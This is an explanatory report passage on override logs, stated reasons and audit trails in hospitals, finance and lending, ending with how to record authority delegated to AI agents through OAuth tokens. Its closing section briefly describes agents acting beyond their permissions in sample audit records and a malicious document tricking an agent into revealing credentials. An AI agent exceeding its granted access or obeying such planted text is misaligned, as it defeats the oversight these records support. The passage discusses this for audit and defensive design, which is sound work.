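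The best-known case is that of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In December 2017 she went to a cabinet to fetch Versed, a sedative, for a patient waiting for a scan. The cabinet listed drugs by their generic names, so typing "VE" did not bring up Versed. Vaught switched to the override, typed the letters again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. The patient, Charlene Murphey, died. In 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide.

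The cabinet's log identified the nurse, the drug and the override. Vaught admitted her mistake but said, according to Kaiser Health News, that nurses at the hospital were using overrides every day at the time, even to get a bag of fluids, and that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 in three days. If so, the log entry did not show that her override was unusual. A reader would have to compare it with everyone else's overrides on the ward to find that out.

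### A justification that colleagues could read

A large American trial suggests that asking doctors for reasons can change what they prescribe. Meeker and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, worked with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They wanted to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for illnesses that antibiotics do not help, such as colds and acute bronchitis. They randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three of the following for 18 months:

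- a screen suggesting other treatments
- a prompt asking the clinician to justify the antibiotic in writing
- a regular email comparing the clinician's prescribing with that of the best performers

The justification prompt told clinicians that their text would appear in the patient's record as an "antibiotic justification note". If they left it blank, the note would read "no justification given". If they cancelled the antibiotic, no note would appear.

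| Intervention | Prescribing rate at start | At 18 months | Extra fall compared with control, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (not statistically significant) |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 |

Antibiotic prescribing also fell among clinicians who did not see the justification prompt, by more than half as much as among those who did, perhaps because both groups knew that researchers were counting their prescriptions. The difference of seven percentage points is still a large effect for a text box. In practices that combined the prompt with peer comparison, 1.4% of the patients who went without antibiotics came back with a possible bacterial infection, against 0.4% in the control group, so there may have been a small harm.

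The trial did not test the prompt against a drop-down list, so any explanation of why it worked better is partly a guess. Interrupting doctors was probably not enough by itself, because the screen of suggested alternatives also interrupted them and had no clear effect. The emails worked without any prompt. Both the emails and the justification note made clinicians feel that someone was judging their prescribing. This fits the flight experiment in the previous section, where students made fewer errors when they had to account for their performance.

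In Riyadh, the quickest way past the menu was to pick a meaningless option, and the prescription still went through. In the trial, a clinician in a hurry could either cancel the antibiotic or leave "no justification given" where the next doctor would see it. The trial's prompt also appeared for only one kind of questionable prescription, so clinicians had less reason to start ignoring it.

The effect faded once the prompt disappeared. Linder and colleagues (2017) found that over the following 12 months, prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control group, so the two no longer differed significantly. The peer comparison group rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% and stayed below the control group. Clinicians seem to have responded to the prompt each time they saw it without forming a lasting habit, so a hospital that wants the benefit has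 to keep the prompt running.

Meeker and colleagues measured prescriptions but not the quality of the notes. A hospital that copies their prompt can expect fewer unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions but would still have to check whether the justifications for the remaining ones are true.

### Breaking the glass

Hospitals restrict who can open a patient's record, but a doctor in an emergency can't wait for permission. Lillian Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), puts the availability of information ahead of privacy in a crisis. Many hospitals therefore let staff "break the glass". The user gives a reason, the system opens the record and logs the access, and someone reviews it afterwards.

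São João hospital in Porto, Portugal, introduced Break The Glass access in May 2009 for reports containing genetic information, which Portuguese law reserves for specialists in the field. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013) describe how it works in *Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses*. When someone outside the authorised group tries to open a genetic report, a window explains the law and the possible consequences. The user can back out or choose one of three reasons: "I belong or should belong to the authorised group", "I have urgency to see this report", or a reason in their own words.

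By the end of 2012, people outside the group had made 5,608 attempts to open genetic reports, and they gave up at the warning in 45% of them. They still accounted for 84% of all successful openings, the same share as before the hospital introduced the warning, so it may have protected privacy less than the 45% suggests. More than half of the reasons people wrote in their own words came from doctors who said they were treating the patient and had ordered the test. There seems to be little reason to make doctors override a warning to read the results of tests they ordered.

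One user claimed 131 times to belong to the authorised group. A reviewer could have verified the claim by checking the list of members once. Either the list was wrong and someone should have corrected it, or the user was giving a false reason. "Urgency", the reason users chose 40% of the time, was much harder to check because the system did not prompt them to enter what was urgent.

In Norwegian hospitals, no one can open a patient's record until there is a decision to treat the patient, according to the health sector's *Fact sheet 14*. If a surgeon books a check-up for next year, for example, that booking gives access to the doctor who carries it out. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access to patient records, distinguishes two kinds of exception. Staff can use "actualization" when they have an ordinary reason that the rules do not cover,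 such as a call from a relative. The other kind is emergency access. Under Norwegian guidance, the hospital should follow up every use of it.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, studied one hospital's access logs and found that staff used exceptions too often for them to count as exceptions. Hystad takes the usual figures from Røstad's later research, which covered one month at eight hospitals in central Norway. Staff used actualization 54,096 times, or for 17% of all record openings. They used emergency access 67 times, which works out at about 0.02%. (Hystad gives 0.07%, which does not fit the other numbers.)

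In the Norwegian data, staff rarely used emergency "break the glass" access, but they used the ordinary exception every day to do work that the access rules had not provided for. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cite a Norwegian figure that sounds more alarming, in which staff authorised themselves to open the records of about half of some 100,000 patients. This figure counts patients, so a record that staff opened 20 times is included even if they used the exception only once.

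Reasons can still be useful when there are too many to read, because they show what is wrong with the rules. In *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, Noer Alassia, Benítez and colleagues studied 20.5 million record openings at a hospital in Buenos Aires, 15% of which required a justification. Of the reasons staff typed, 52% were nonsense or unclear acronyms, but 19% came from nutrition staff, 12% concerned referrals and 12% concerned billing. The hospital could write rules for these cases and stop asking staff to justify them.

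Over time, staff in Buenos Aires typed fewer reasons and more often chose "patient under my care", which took only two clicks. The researchers suspect that staff were choosing the fastest option, and point out that the system did not check whether the reason was true. An auditor reading only the later entries might conclude that staff had become more careful about whose records they opened.

### Choosing which accesses to review

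Staff at Rikshospitalet in Oslo looked up patient records more than a million times in October 2010, so nobody could check every lookup. Hystad describes how Norwegian hospitals choose which ones to check. They make spot checks, investigate when a patient asks who has read their record, and check who has read the records of well-known people. Some check only the logs of exceptions, but there are still a huge number of exceptions, and this method misses an employee who has ordinary access to a neighbour's record and reads it out of curiosity.

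Oslo University Hospital, which includes Rikshospitalet, also tried software that searches for unusual patterns. The project team came up with 17 patterns that might indicate snooping and tested eight of them on 7.3 million lookups. The software gave 150 lookups an especially high score, and the hospital passed 29 of these to the heads of clinics. That is a manageable number to review. The hospital would need to find out how much snooping there was among the remaining lookups to know whether the software catches most of it, for example by hiding some staged cases in the log.

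Software that detects suspicious access makes little use of the reasons staff enter. In a review of 18 studies, Yeng and colleagues found stated reasons used as an input only once. The software usually relied on the user, the patient, the time and the device. This makes sense because someone who is snooping is unlikely to enter the real reason.

Simple, prompt review can reduce repeat violations. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, an American hospital's monitoring system identified 444 employees who had opened records without permission. The hospital emailed 219 of them that night to say that it had noticed. Among employees who got the email, 2% did it again, compared with 40% of those who did not.

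Staff who know about the log may also avoid records they ought to read. Hystad cites a Norwegian survey in which 5% of respondents said they had at least once left information unread because the hospital could trace the access. In another survey, 15% agreed at least slightly that logging had stopped them from reading something they needed for their work. Hospitals should therefore make clear that they are looking for snooping and will not punish a doctor for checking a record out of caution.

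### Which fields the data standards provide

When one hospital sends records to another, both systems need to use the same fields for the same information. Much health software uses FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard from the organisation HL7 that divides information into units called resources. A Provenance resource describes how another resource, such as a prescription, was created or changed. The table shows its main fields in release 4 of the standard, with entries for doctor 2086's prescription.

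| Provenance field | Meaning | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| target | What the entry is about | The order for co-trimoxazole |
| recorded | When the system saved the entry | 12 May 2026, 10:20 |
| agent: who | The person, organisation or device that took part | Doctor 2086 |
| agent: on behalf of | Whom that agent was acting for | The consultant in charge, if doctor 2086 was carrying out the consultant's instruction |
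| policy | The policy or plan behind the activity | The hospital's prescribing policy |
| reason | The purpose of the activity, usually as a code | Treatment |
| signature | An optional digital signature | None |

"On behalf of" is the closest of these to the delegations in public agencies, but it is much weaker because it names the consultant without showing that the consultant gave the instruction or that doctor 2086 was allowed to follow it. An auditor would need a separate document for that.

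The reason field is also narrower than it sounds. Its standard codes include treatment, emergency treatment and "break the glass", but "treatment" would fit almost every prescription. In release 5, HL7 gave the field a more accurate name, "authorization".

The reason for overriding the warning belongs in a different resource, DetectedIssue, which describes problems such as dangerous drug combinations. Its "mitigation" field covers both steps the clinician has taken to address the problem and steps the clinician has committed to take. Slight and colleagues found a large gap between what clinicians committed to do and what they did, so a hospital that uses this field should record separately whether a promised test took place.

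FHIR's AuditEvent resource can record breaking the glass because it logs activity of every kind, including reading and failed attempts. Provenance is little use for this, because it records changes and reading a record doesn't change it. AuditEvent's fields cover the type of event, the action (create, read, update, delete or execute), the time, the outcome, the people or systems involved, the purpose of use, the data that someone opened and the system that reported the event. *Norwegian profiling work on AuditEvent* (Elde, 2024) describes work in Norway on using the resource to log access to documents shared between health organisations.

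Most of these fields are optional. A hospital can follow the standard perfectly and still send a record with no reason in it.

### What the regulations require

American and European rules on electronic records say more about logging than about reasons.

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires | Does it require a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule (United States) | Systems with electronic patient data at health providers, insurers and their contractors | Mechanisms that "record and examine activity", regular review of logs, and a procedure for emergency access | No |
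| 21 CFR Part 11 (United States) | Electronic records that companies keep under Food and Drug Administration rules, for example on drug manufacturing | Secure, time-stamped audit trails that show who created, changed or deleted records and keep earlier entries visible | No, but a signature must show its meaning, such as "review" or "approval" |
| Annex 11, 2011 version (European Union) | Computer systems in the manufacture of medicines | An audit trail where a risk assessment calls for one, with regular review | Yes, for changing or deleting relevant data |

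HIPAA is the only one of the three that generally applies to an American hospital's patient records. It lets the hospital decide which events to log, how much detail to record and how often to review the logs. Breaking the glass (overriding a restriction on access to a record) would not by itself violate the audit rule if the user gave no reason or typed a meaningless one such as "Gjgfh".

Part 11's requirement to state what a signature means would be worth copying in hospitals. The Riyadh menu offered both "physician reviewed" and "physician approved" without explaining either, although the two mean different things.

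The European Commission published a draft revision of Annex 11 in July 2025 and took comments until 7 October. The draft would strengthen the requirement for audit trails and have them record who made a change, what they changed, when and why. The 2011 version applies until a final revision takes effect.

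## Recording human and automated decisions in finance

A European investment firm that trades a share or a bond must send its regulator a transaction report, normally by the end of the next working day. The report must identify the person or algorithm behind the firm's decisions, so the firm has less freedom than a hospital to leave a field blank.

### Identifying the person or the algorithm

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) calls for identifying the people and algorithms that make investment decisions because they may be responsible for market abuse, such as trading on inside information. It has separate fields for the decision to trade and the decision about how to carry out the trade.

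Suppose a portfolio manager buys 10,000 shares for a client who has left investment decisions to the firm. One of the firm's algorithms then chooses the exchange and the timing. With sample codes from guidelines by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2016), the main entries would be:

| Field | What it records | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Time of the trade | 5 May 2026, 09:10:33.124 |
| 57 | Who or what decided to buy | CA1112223334445555 (the manager's passport) |
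| 59 | Who or what carried out the purchase | 4567EFZ (the algorithm) |

A staff number such as 4417 identifies someone only within the agency that issued it, but a passport number can help a regulator recognise the same manager at another firm, at least until the passport expires.

If the client had chosen the shares and the firm had acted for the client, field 57 would be empty. If the client had also dictated how to carry out the trade, field 59 would contain the code "NORE". But when a firm trades with its own money, it counts as having made the investment decision even if a client started the process.

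A person and an algorithm often both contribute to a decision. For example, an algorithm might suggest buying 20,000 shares and the manager might cut that to 10,000. Each field has room for only one answer, so the firm must decide which was primarily responsible. ESMA leaves this to the firm's own governance model. Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has a British copy of the rule on investment decisions made by several people. That copy, *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, requires the firm to set its criteria in advance. The Commission's regulation takes the same approach to execution, including when a person and an algorithm share the work.

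A firm could, for example, name the person whenever someone can change an order before it leaves the firm. The manager who halved the order would then appear in field 57, but so would a manager who clicked "accept" without reading it. Setting the criteria in advance stops the firm from waiting to see whether a trade looks suspicious and then blaming the software, but it doesn't show the regulator how much the person contributed.

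The code that identifies an algorithm has to be unique to one set of program code or one trading strategy, and the firm can never reuse it. A reader can use it to find the right software, but a regulator will also want to know who allowed that software to trade. European rules require someone designated by senior management to authorise each trading algorithm before the firm deploys it or substantially updates it. Like the Australian official who arranged for a program to cancel medicine registrations, this person makes one choice that covers thousands of later decisions.

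The firm therefore needs a list that connects each code to its authorisation. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, the FCA's 2025 review of algorithmic trading controls found that the best firms had inventories that went beyond a simple list. At weaker firms, compliance staff were only superficially involved, which made it hard for them to challenge the business.

### Changes to the reports in 2025 and 2026

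The EU and Britain both want to make transaction reporting cheaper. According to RegAlert's summary, *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (2025), ESMA decided in June 2025 not to change the current standard in isolation because much of the burden comes from overlapping sets of rules. In July 2026 ESMA recommended a single framework under which firms would report each trade once. Its *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) also lists optional fields that supervisors should stop prioritising in the meantime. Fields 57 and 59 are not on the list, but ESMA has not yet chosen the fields for the new framework.

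Britain has gone further, with final rules that cut the number of fields from 65 to 52 from 3 April 2028 (the FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026)). The rules also change what trading venues, such as stock exchanges, must say about decision-makers when reporting trades for members outside the reporting rules. Katten's *Improving UK transaction reporting* explains that decision-makers' personal details often caused errors in these reports and discouraged some participants, and that the FCA had proposed dropping them. Under the final rules, venues will instead be able to enter a new code, "NPEX", which means that a person made the decision and the venue does not have to identify them (Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026)).

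This seems a reasonable compromise, as the regulator can still tell human decisions from automated ones, though it will have to ask the member which person made a human decision.

Both regulators also want to reduce how far back firms must normally correct their reports, from five years to three. If a firm discovers in the fourth year that it named the wrong trader, the regulator's data may stay wrong.

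### The Citigroup error of 2 May 2022

A transaction report can identify a trader correctly but reveal little about the trader's intent. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London investment firm wanted to sell European shares worth US$58 million to hedge part of a client's trade. The order screen had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about US$7,700, so the order came to US$444 billion across 349 stocks.

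The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the trader then checked the size, but only in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used a price of minus one. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the real value.

At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is responsible for regulating the firm's financial soundness, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks. A trader can override only soft blocks. The window had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override without scrolling down.

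The soft block about the order's total value was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price it showed only that the software could not find the total. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final confirmation window that showed the value of the remaining orders as about US$196 billion.

| What happened to the order | Stocks | Value (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | 444 billion |
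| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | 248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | 7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | 163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | 24.6 billion |

The trading system was selling the shares in small batches over the day, which limited the damage. The trader noticed an odd figure in a risk report at 09:07 and cancelled the order at 09:10. By then the firm had sold shares worth US$1.4 billion. Within five minutes of the first sales, a European share index had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close.

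Two teams were supposed to catch such errors. One received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. The other sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

Citigroup lost US$48 million on the trades. In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, each after a 30% discount for settling.

### What an override log could prove

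A log of the trader's clicks proves that someone using the trader's account dismissed the warnings, and when, but not that the trader knowingly accepted the risk. One click dismissed 646 soft warnings, most of which had never appeared on the screen. Even if the system had logged each one separately, all 646 entries would have reflected the same moment of inattention.

Asking the trader for a reason would probably not have helped much, because the trader thought the order was for US$58 million and could sincerely have typed "hedge, size checked". Clinicians in the antibiotic trial, by contrast, knew which drug they were prescribing. Making the trader retype the order's total value before continuing would have been better, because it is hard to copy out 196,000,000,000 while believing it says 58,000,000.

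The log could not stop the order either, because trading began within a minute of the warnings. The firm's New York desk had blocked orders above a set total value since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was US$4 billion. A similar hard block in London would have stopped the whole order, but the London desk did not add one until 11 days after the error.

Override records would have been more useful before that day. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether overrides of soft blocks in this system were appropriate. That November, another trader closed the same kind of warning window and sent an order with the wrong price limits. The trader explained that the window appeared frequently. A supervisor who had looked at how quickly traders dismissed these warnings might have concluded that they had stopped reading them, as researchers found with warnings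 in hospitals.

### Separation of duties

The London trader entered the order, overrode the warnings and confirmed the sale without needing anyone else's approval. Finance departments, by contrast, usually have one person enter an outgoing payment and another approve it, an arrangement called separation of duties. The software should prevent anyone from doing both for the same payment.

Approval limits determine who must approve a payment that someone else has entered. Suppose a clerk enters an invoice for 48,000 and a manager with a limit of 50,000 approves it. A payment of 90,000 would have to go to the finance director, but the clerk could avoid that by splitting it into two payments of 45,000, each within the manager's limit. Each approval record would look correct on its own, so an auditor has to add up payments to the same supplier over several days to find the split.

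Limits also offer little protection if the people they restrict can change them. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup traders made about 985 changes to a limit in another system, which generated price quotes for clients. Only 31 of the changes were increases, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, so most were probably harmless. But an internal council should have approved such changes, and the traders did not know this, nor did the software enforce it.

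Having more people check a payment does not guarantee that one of them will notice a mistake. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send about US$7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them nearly US$900 million of its own money. One person had entered the payment, another had checked it, and a senior manager had approved it. A federal court in New York found in 2021 that all three had misunderstood the same settings and thought the loan principal would go to an internal account.

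The software had displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but this was unhelpful because some money was supposed to leave and the warning gave no amount. A court let the lenders keep about US$500 million, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in 2022.

Three people did approve the payment, and a record would have correctly identified them. But their approvals were not independent checks on the amount, because all three relied on the same mistaken idea of what the settings did. Showing the final approver the exact sum about to leave the bank would have been more useful than adding a fourth approver.

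### Journal entries and management override

Separation of duties works less well against senior managers, who can tell both of the people involved what to do. Auditors call this management override of controls, a term that covers any way managers get around a company's controls, including ways that don't involve software.

The classic example is the American telecoms company WorldCom, which in 2001 and early 2002 moved about US$3.8 billion of ordinary network costs into asset accounts, making its profits look much larger. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, directed the scheme, and accountants carried it out with journal entries, which are direct adjustments to a company's books. Anyone reading the books could find the adjustments and the staff who had entered them, but an entry made under pressure from Sullivan looked like any other entry by the same person.

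International and American auditing standards treat management override as a risk at every company, however honest its managers seem. They require auditors to test journal entries. Auditors typically look for:

- entries by people who rarely make them, such as a finance director
- entries made at the end of the year or after the books have closed
- entries with little or no explanation
- round amounts, or accounts the company seldom uses

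If the finance director posted exactly 5,000,000 to a rarely used account at 23:40 on 31 December, with the explanation "adj", all four tests would flag the entry. It could still be legitimate, since companies make many proper adjustments at the end of the year, so the auditor has to ask for the contract, invoice or calculation behind it. The tests only help choose which entries to examine, and a careful fraudster can avoid them by entering an unrounded amount, such as 4,983,217, on an ordinary working day in October.

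Auditors also ask accounting staff whether they have seen anything unusual. At WorldCom, auditors could have learned more from that question than from the user names, because some accountants had objected to the entries before making them. A revised international standard on fraud applies to financial years that start on or after 15 December 2026.

### Overriding a credit score

A lender's rule system gives each loan applicant a score and recommends refusing anyone below a cut-off. A loan officer may override the recommendation by approving an applicant who scored too low or refusing one who scored high enough. The officer normally picks a reason code, such as "long employment with same employer", from a list, and the lender can count these codes across thousands of applications.

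Suppose the cut-off is 640 and the lender looks at everyone who scored between 620 and 639.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Approved by override | 40 (20%) | 10 (10%) |
| Refused | 160 | 90 |

If the groups are of different races, the lender should be worried. A gap this large would arise by chance only about three times in 100. It might still have an innocent explanation, for example if more people in Group A had been in the same job for years.

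The lender cannot settle this from the reason codes, because they cover only the 50 people officers approved. It has to read the files of the 250 refused applicants and look for people in Group B with equally long employment. The British immigration tool IPIC leaves the same gap.

In 1999 the US Justice Department accused Deposit Guaranty National Bank in Mississippi of letting staff override credit scores in ways that disadvantaged Black applicants, and the bank settled.

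In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau narrowed Regulation B, its rule against discrimination in lending, so that it no longer covers policies that are neutral on paper but have unequal effects. Treating similar applicants differently because of their race or sex is still illegal. Such unequal treatment is the main danger with overrides, so lenders have as much reason as before to monitor them.

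Overrides can also show that the score is wrong. If the score predicts that 10% of borrowers in this range will default, the 50 approved by override should produce about five defaults. Only two defaults would suggest that loan officers know something the score leaves out. But even if the score were right, two or fewer would default by chance about one time in nine, so the lender should wait for more loans before changing anything. The lender will also never learn whether the 250 people it refused would have repaid.

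American bank regulators made a similar point in their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. They told banks to analyse overrides, and said a model may need rebuilding if overrides are frequent or consistently improve the results. In April 2026 the regulators replaced this guidance with a version that does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The 2011 advice on overrides is still sensible for any system that produces a score.

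### Giving reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, and this duty survived the changes of 2026. A lender must generally tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses a consumer, it must also give specific reasons or explain how to ask for them. Under Regulation B, it is not specific enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or to cite the lender's internal policies.

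Under the official commentary on Regulation B, when software and a person both take part in a credit decision, the reasons given for a denial must come from whichever part of the process the applicant failed.

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| Score too low, refused without further review | Factors in the score, such as missed payments |
| Score high enough, but the officer refused | What the officer considered, such as unverified income |
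| Score too low, then the officer reviewed and refused | Both |

A lender can reliably tell an applicant why it refused a loan only if it recorded the automated score and the officer's decision separately. Suppose an applicant scored 660, above the cut-off, but an officer refused the loan because the applicant's payslips looked altered. If the officer recorded only "refused", the software may fill in the refusal letter with the factors that lowered the score most, such as a short credit history. The applicant could then spend a year building a credit history and be refused again because of the same payslips.

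The duty is stricter than the one in the EU mobile phone contract case because the lender has to act without waiting for the applicant to ask for an explanation of the logic, but weaker because a list of main reasons does not show how much each one mattered. Lenders generally have to keep consumer applications, and the information used to evaluate them, for 25 months, which gives an examiner time to compare the letter with the file.

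### Rule 17a-4

All of these checks assume that nobody has secretly changed the file. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule 17a-4 governs how brokers store their records. For 25 years, it required brokers to keep electronic records in storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. In October 2022 the Commission amended the rule to also allow storage in which brokers can alter records, if the system keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of the changes.

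Suppose a broker records an order as "buy 500", and at 16:20 an employee corrects it to "buy 5,000". With unalterable storage, the system keeps the original and saves the correction as a new record. Under the alternative, the employee can edit the record itself, but the system must save the change, its date and time and, where applicable, the identity of the person who made it. It must also keep enough information to recreate the original.

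Both methods let an examiner see that the order was once recorded as 500, but they do not prove that the customer wanted 500, because they would also preserve a false first entry. The rule also does not require the employee to explain the change, although the EU's rules for medicine manufacturers do. A broker would still be wise to ask for a reason, since an increase from 500 to 5,000 could be a corrected typing error or an attempt to hide one.

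### Two people and two records

Storing the clerk's entry and the manager's approval separately helps when an amount changes after approval. Suppose the clerk at the invented company changes the payment from 48,000 to 84,000 after the manager has approved it. If the company keeps a single record with an "approved by" field, the manager is now recorded as having approved 84,000. The manager can deny this but has no evidence to show an auditor.

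If the approval system keeps its own copy of what the manager saw, the auditor finds an approval for 48,000, an entry for 84,000 and a bank statement showing that 84,000 left the account. The clerk controls only the entry, so to hide the change, the clerk would need help from the manager or access to the approval system, and would still have to explain the bank statement.

Officer 4417 decides late claims and also writes the only account of each decision, much as the London trader both entered an order and confirmed it. This is probably acceptable for a claim of 3,200, because assigning a second officer to every claim would be expensive. The agency can still store the hospital letter and the call log where the officer cannot edit them.

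## Passing a person's authority to an AI agent

The record of the late claim is useful partly because only one person works under staff number 4417. Suppose the officer uses an AI agent, an AI system that acts through software tools on behalf of a person or organisation. The quickest way to set it up is to give it the officer's login. When the agent then searches the helpline's call log and sends a claimant a letter, the records of both actions show that officer 4417 did them.

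If the letter contains a false statement, nobody can tell from the log whether the officer or the agent wrote the letter. An officer can therefore blame the agent for a letter they wrote themselves, and an officer who never saw the letter cannot prove it. The login also lets the agent do everything the officer can, including accepting late claims, even though the officer only wanted help with a letter.

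*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) lists what an outside party should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent is acting for, and that the agent has permission for the specific action. If the agent uses the person's login, the outside party can identify the person but cannot tell that an agent is acting.

### Naming both the person and the agent

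OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account without giving it the password. For officer 4417 it would work like this:

1. The agent asks for access to the call log. The officer's browser opens a page on the agency's authorization server, a component that the agent does not control.
2. The officer logs in there and approves the access.
3. The server records the permission, called a grant, and gives the agent an access token, a short piece of data that states what the agent may do and until when.
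4. The agent presents the token to the call log, which checks it and answers.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends this route when a user delegates to an agent. It adds that the language model inside the agent must not have access to the agent's credentials, because a malicious document could trick the model into revealing them.

An agent can also exchange one token for another. The rules for this come from Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard published in January 2020 that covers both delegation and impersonation. With delegation, the new token names the person and the agent separately:

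```
{
  "sub": "officer-4417",
  "act": { "sub": "claims-agent-7" },
  "aud": "call-log",
  "scope": "calls.read",
  "exp": 1780482600
}
```

The first "sub" identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" identifies the agent. The token only allows the agent to read the call log, and it expires at 10:30 UTC on 3 June 2026. The last number is that time in seconds since 1970.

With impersonation, the token has no "act" entry, so its entry in the call log looks the same as one made with a token the officer obtained personally, or with the borrowed login. Impersonation is still safer than sharing a password, because the server can limit the token to reading calls and make it expire after half an hour. It also suits older software that expects only a user name. But an agency that relies on the call log to find out who acted needs delegation.

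Even with delegation, tokens do not always record the agent's name in the same place. In the ordinary access tokens that Kasselman and colleagues describe, the name is in the "client_id" entry. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards have no consistent way to show who is acting for whom across different kinds of token. An auditor who searches only for "act" could therefore miss an agent.

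Many services can't produce such tokens yet. According to API Evangelist, a site that tracks how companies open their systems to other software, few providers pass basic checks such as issuing a token for the user who delegated rather than for a shared account. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 30 deployed agent systems in which only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. That figure is old for such a fast-moving field.

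The token also leaves out the task. The permission "calls.read" would look the same whether the officer was checking a claimant's story or looking up a neighbour, so the log can show that the agent had permission to read a call without showing that the officer wanted it to. Kasselman and colleagues call the task a "mission" and expect someone to translate it into permissions before the agent asks for access, but they leave open how.

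### One task from officer to call log

On 3 June, officer 4417 is working on another late claim and tells claims-agent-7 to find out whether the claimant rang in the week after leaving hospital, and to draft a letter asking for anything missing. The agent starts a sub-agent, search-agent-3, to search the call log.

| Party | What it may do | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Officer 4417 | Read claims and calls, write to claimants, accept late claims under 5,000 | The officer's delegation ends |
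| claims-agent-7 | Read this claim and its calls, save a draft letter | 10:30 |
| search-agent-3 | Read this claim's calls from one week | 10:10 |

The permissions get narrower at each step, and neither agent receives the officer's power to accept late claims. A token alone could not give an agent that power, because it controls only what the software allows, and the law determines who may decide.

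*SentinelAgent* (2026) defines a valid chain of delegation tokens formally. A human user must issue the first token, whoever receives one token must issue the next, and each token must contain a hash of the previous one (a short code that changes if anyone alters it). All of this could hold even if claims-agent-7 gave search-agent-3 more access than it had itself, so an auditor also has to check that the scopes shrink:

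scope(officer 4417) ⊇ scope(claims-agent-7) ⊇ scope(search-agent-3)

Software can enforce limits on an agent's authority with little delay. *AIP* (2026) describes tokens that carry authority, which agents can narrow as they pass the tokens on. In a test with several agents, the tokens added 0.086% to the total response time. The protocol also blocked all 600 attacks in its designers' tests, though other people might devise different attacks.

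The sub-agent's token would name officer 4417 as "sub", search-agent-3 as "act", and claims-agent-7 in a second "act" inside that one. Under the token exchange standard, access to the call log depends only on the officer and the current agent. The names of earlier agents are informational, so they are mainly useful to an auditor.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes four types of record, linked by a shared identifier, for tasks like this.

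| Record type | What it captures | Entry for this task | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, answers, approvals and refusals | 10:00: officer 4417's instruction | The screen the officer used |
| Authorization transition | Every change in what someone may do | 10:01: claims-agent-7 gains access to the claim until 10:30 | The authorization server |
| Delegation | Authority passing from one party to another | 10:02: claims-agent-7 lets search-agent-3 read one week of calls | The authorization server, if it issues the narrower token |
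| Action | What happened at the service | 10:03: search-agent-3 reads a call | The call log |

The last column is a suggestion for the invented agency. Kuehlewind and Birkholz assign the action and delegation records to the agent in their overview, but they also want each service to log requests as it received them, not as the agent reported them. The service's log is better evidence because the agent does not control the service.

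The authorization transition record is the most useful addition to an ordinary log. Without it, an auditor can see that search-agent-3 read a call at 10:03 but has to guess what the agent was allowed to do at that moment. Officer 4417's expired delegation raised the same problem.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz's sample records happen to demonstrate this. An agent adds an event to a user's calendar at 10:00, apparently with permission to write to it. But another record with the same shared identifier shows that the agent could only read the calendar until the user granted write permission at 10:02. At 10:01 the agent lets a sub-agent send email, although no sample shows that the agent could send email itself. The sample token's expiry time is also 14 May 2024, two years before the events.

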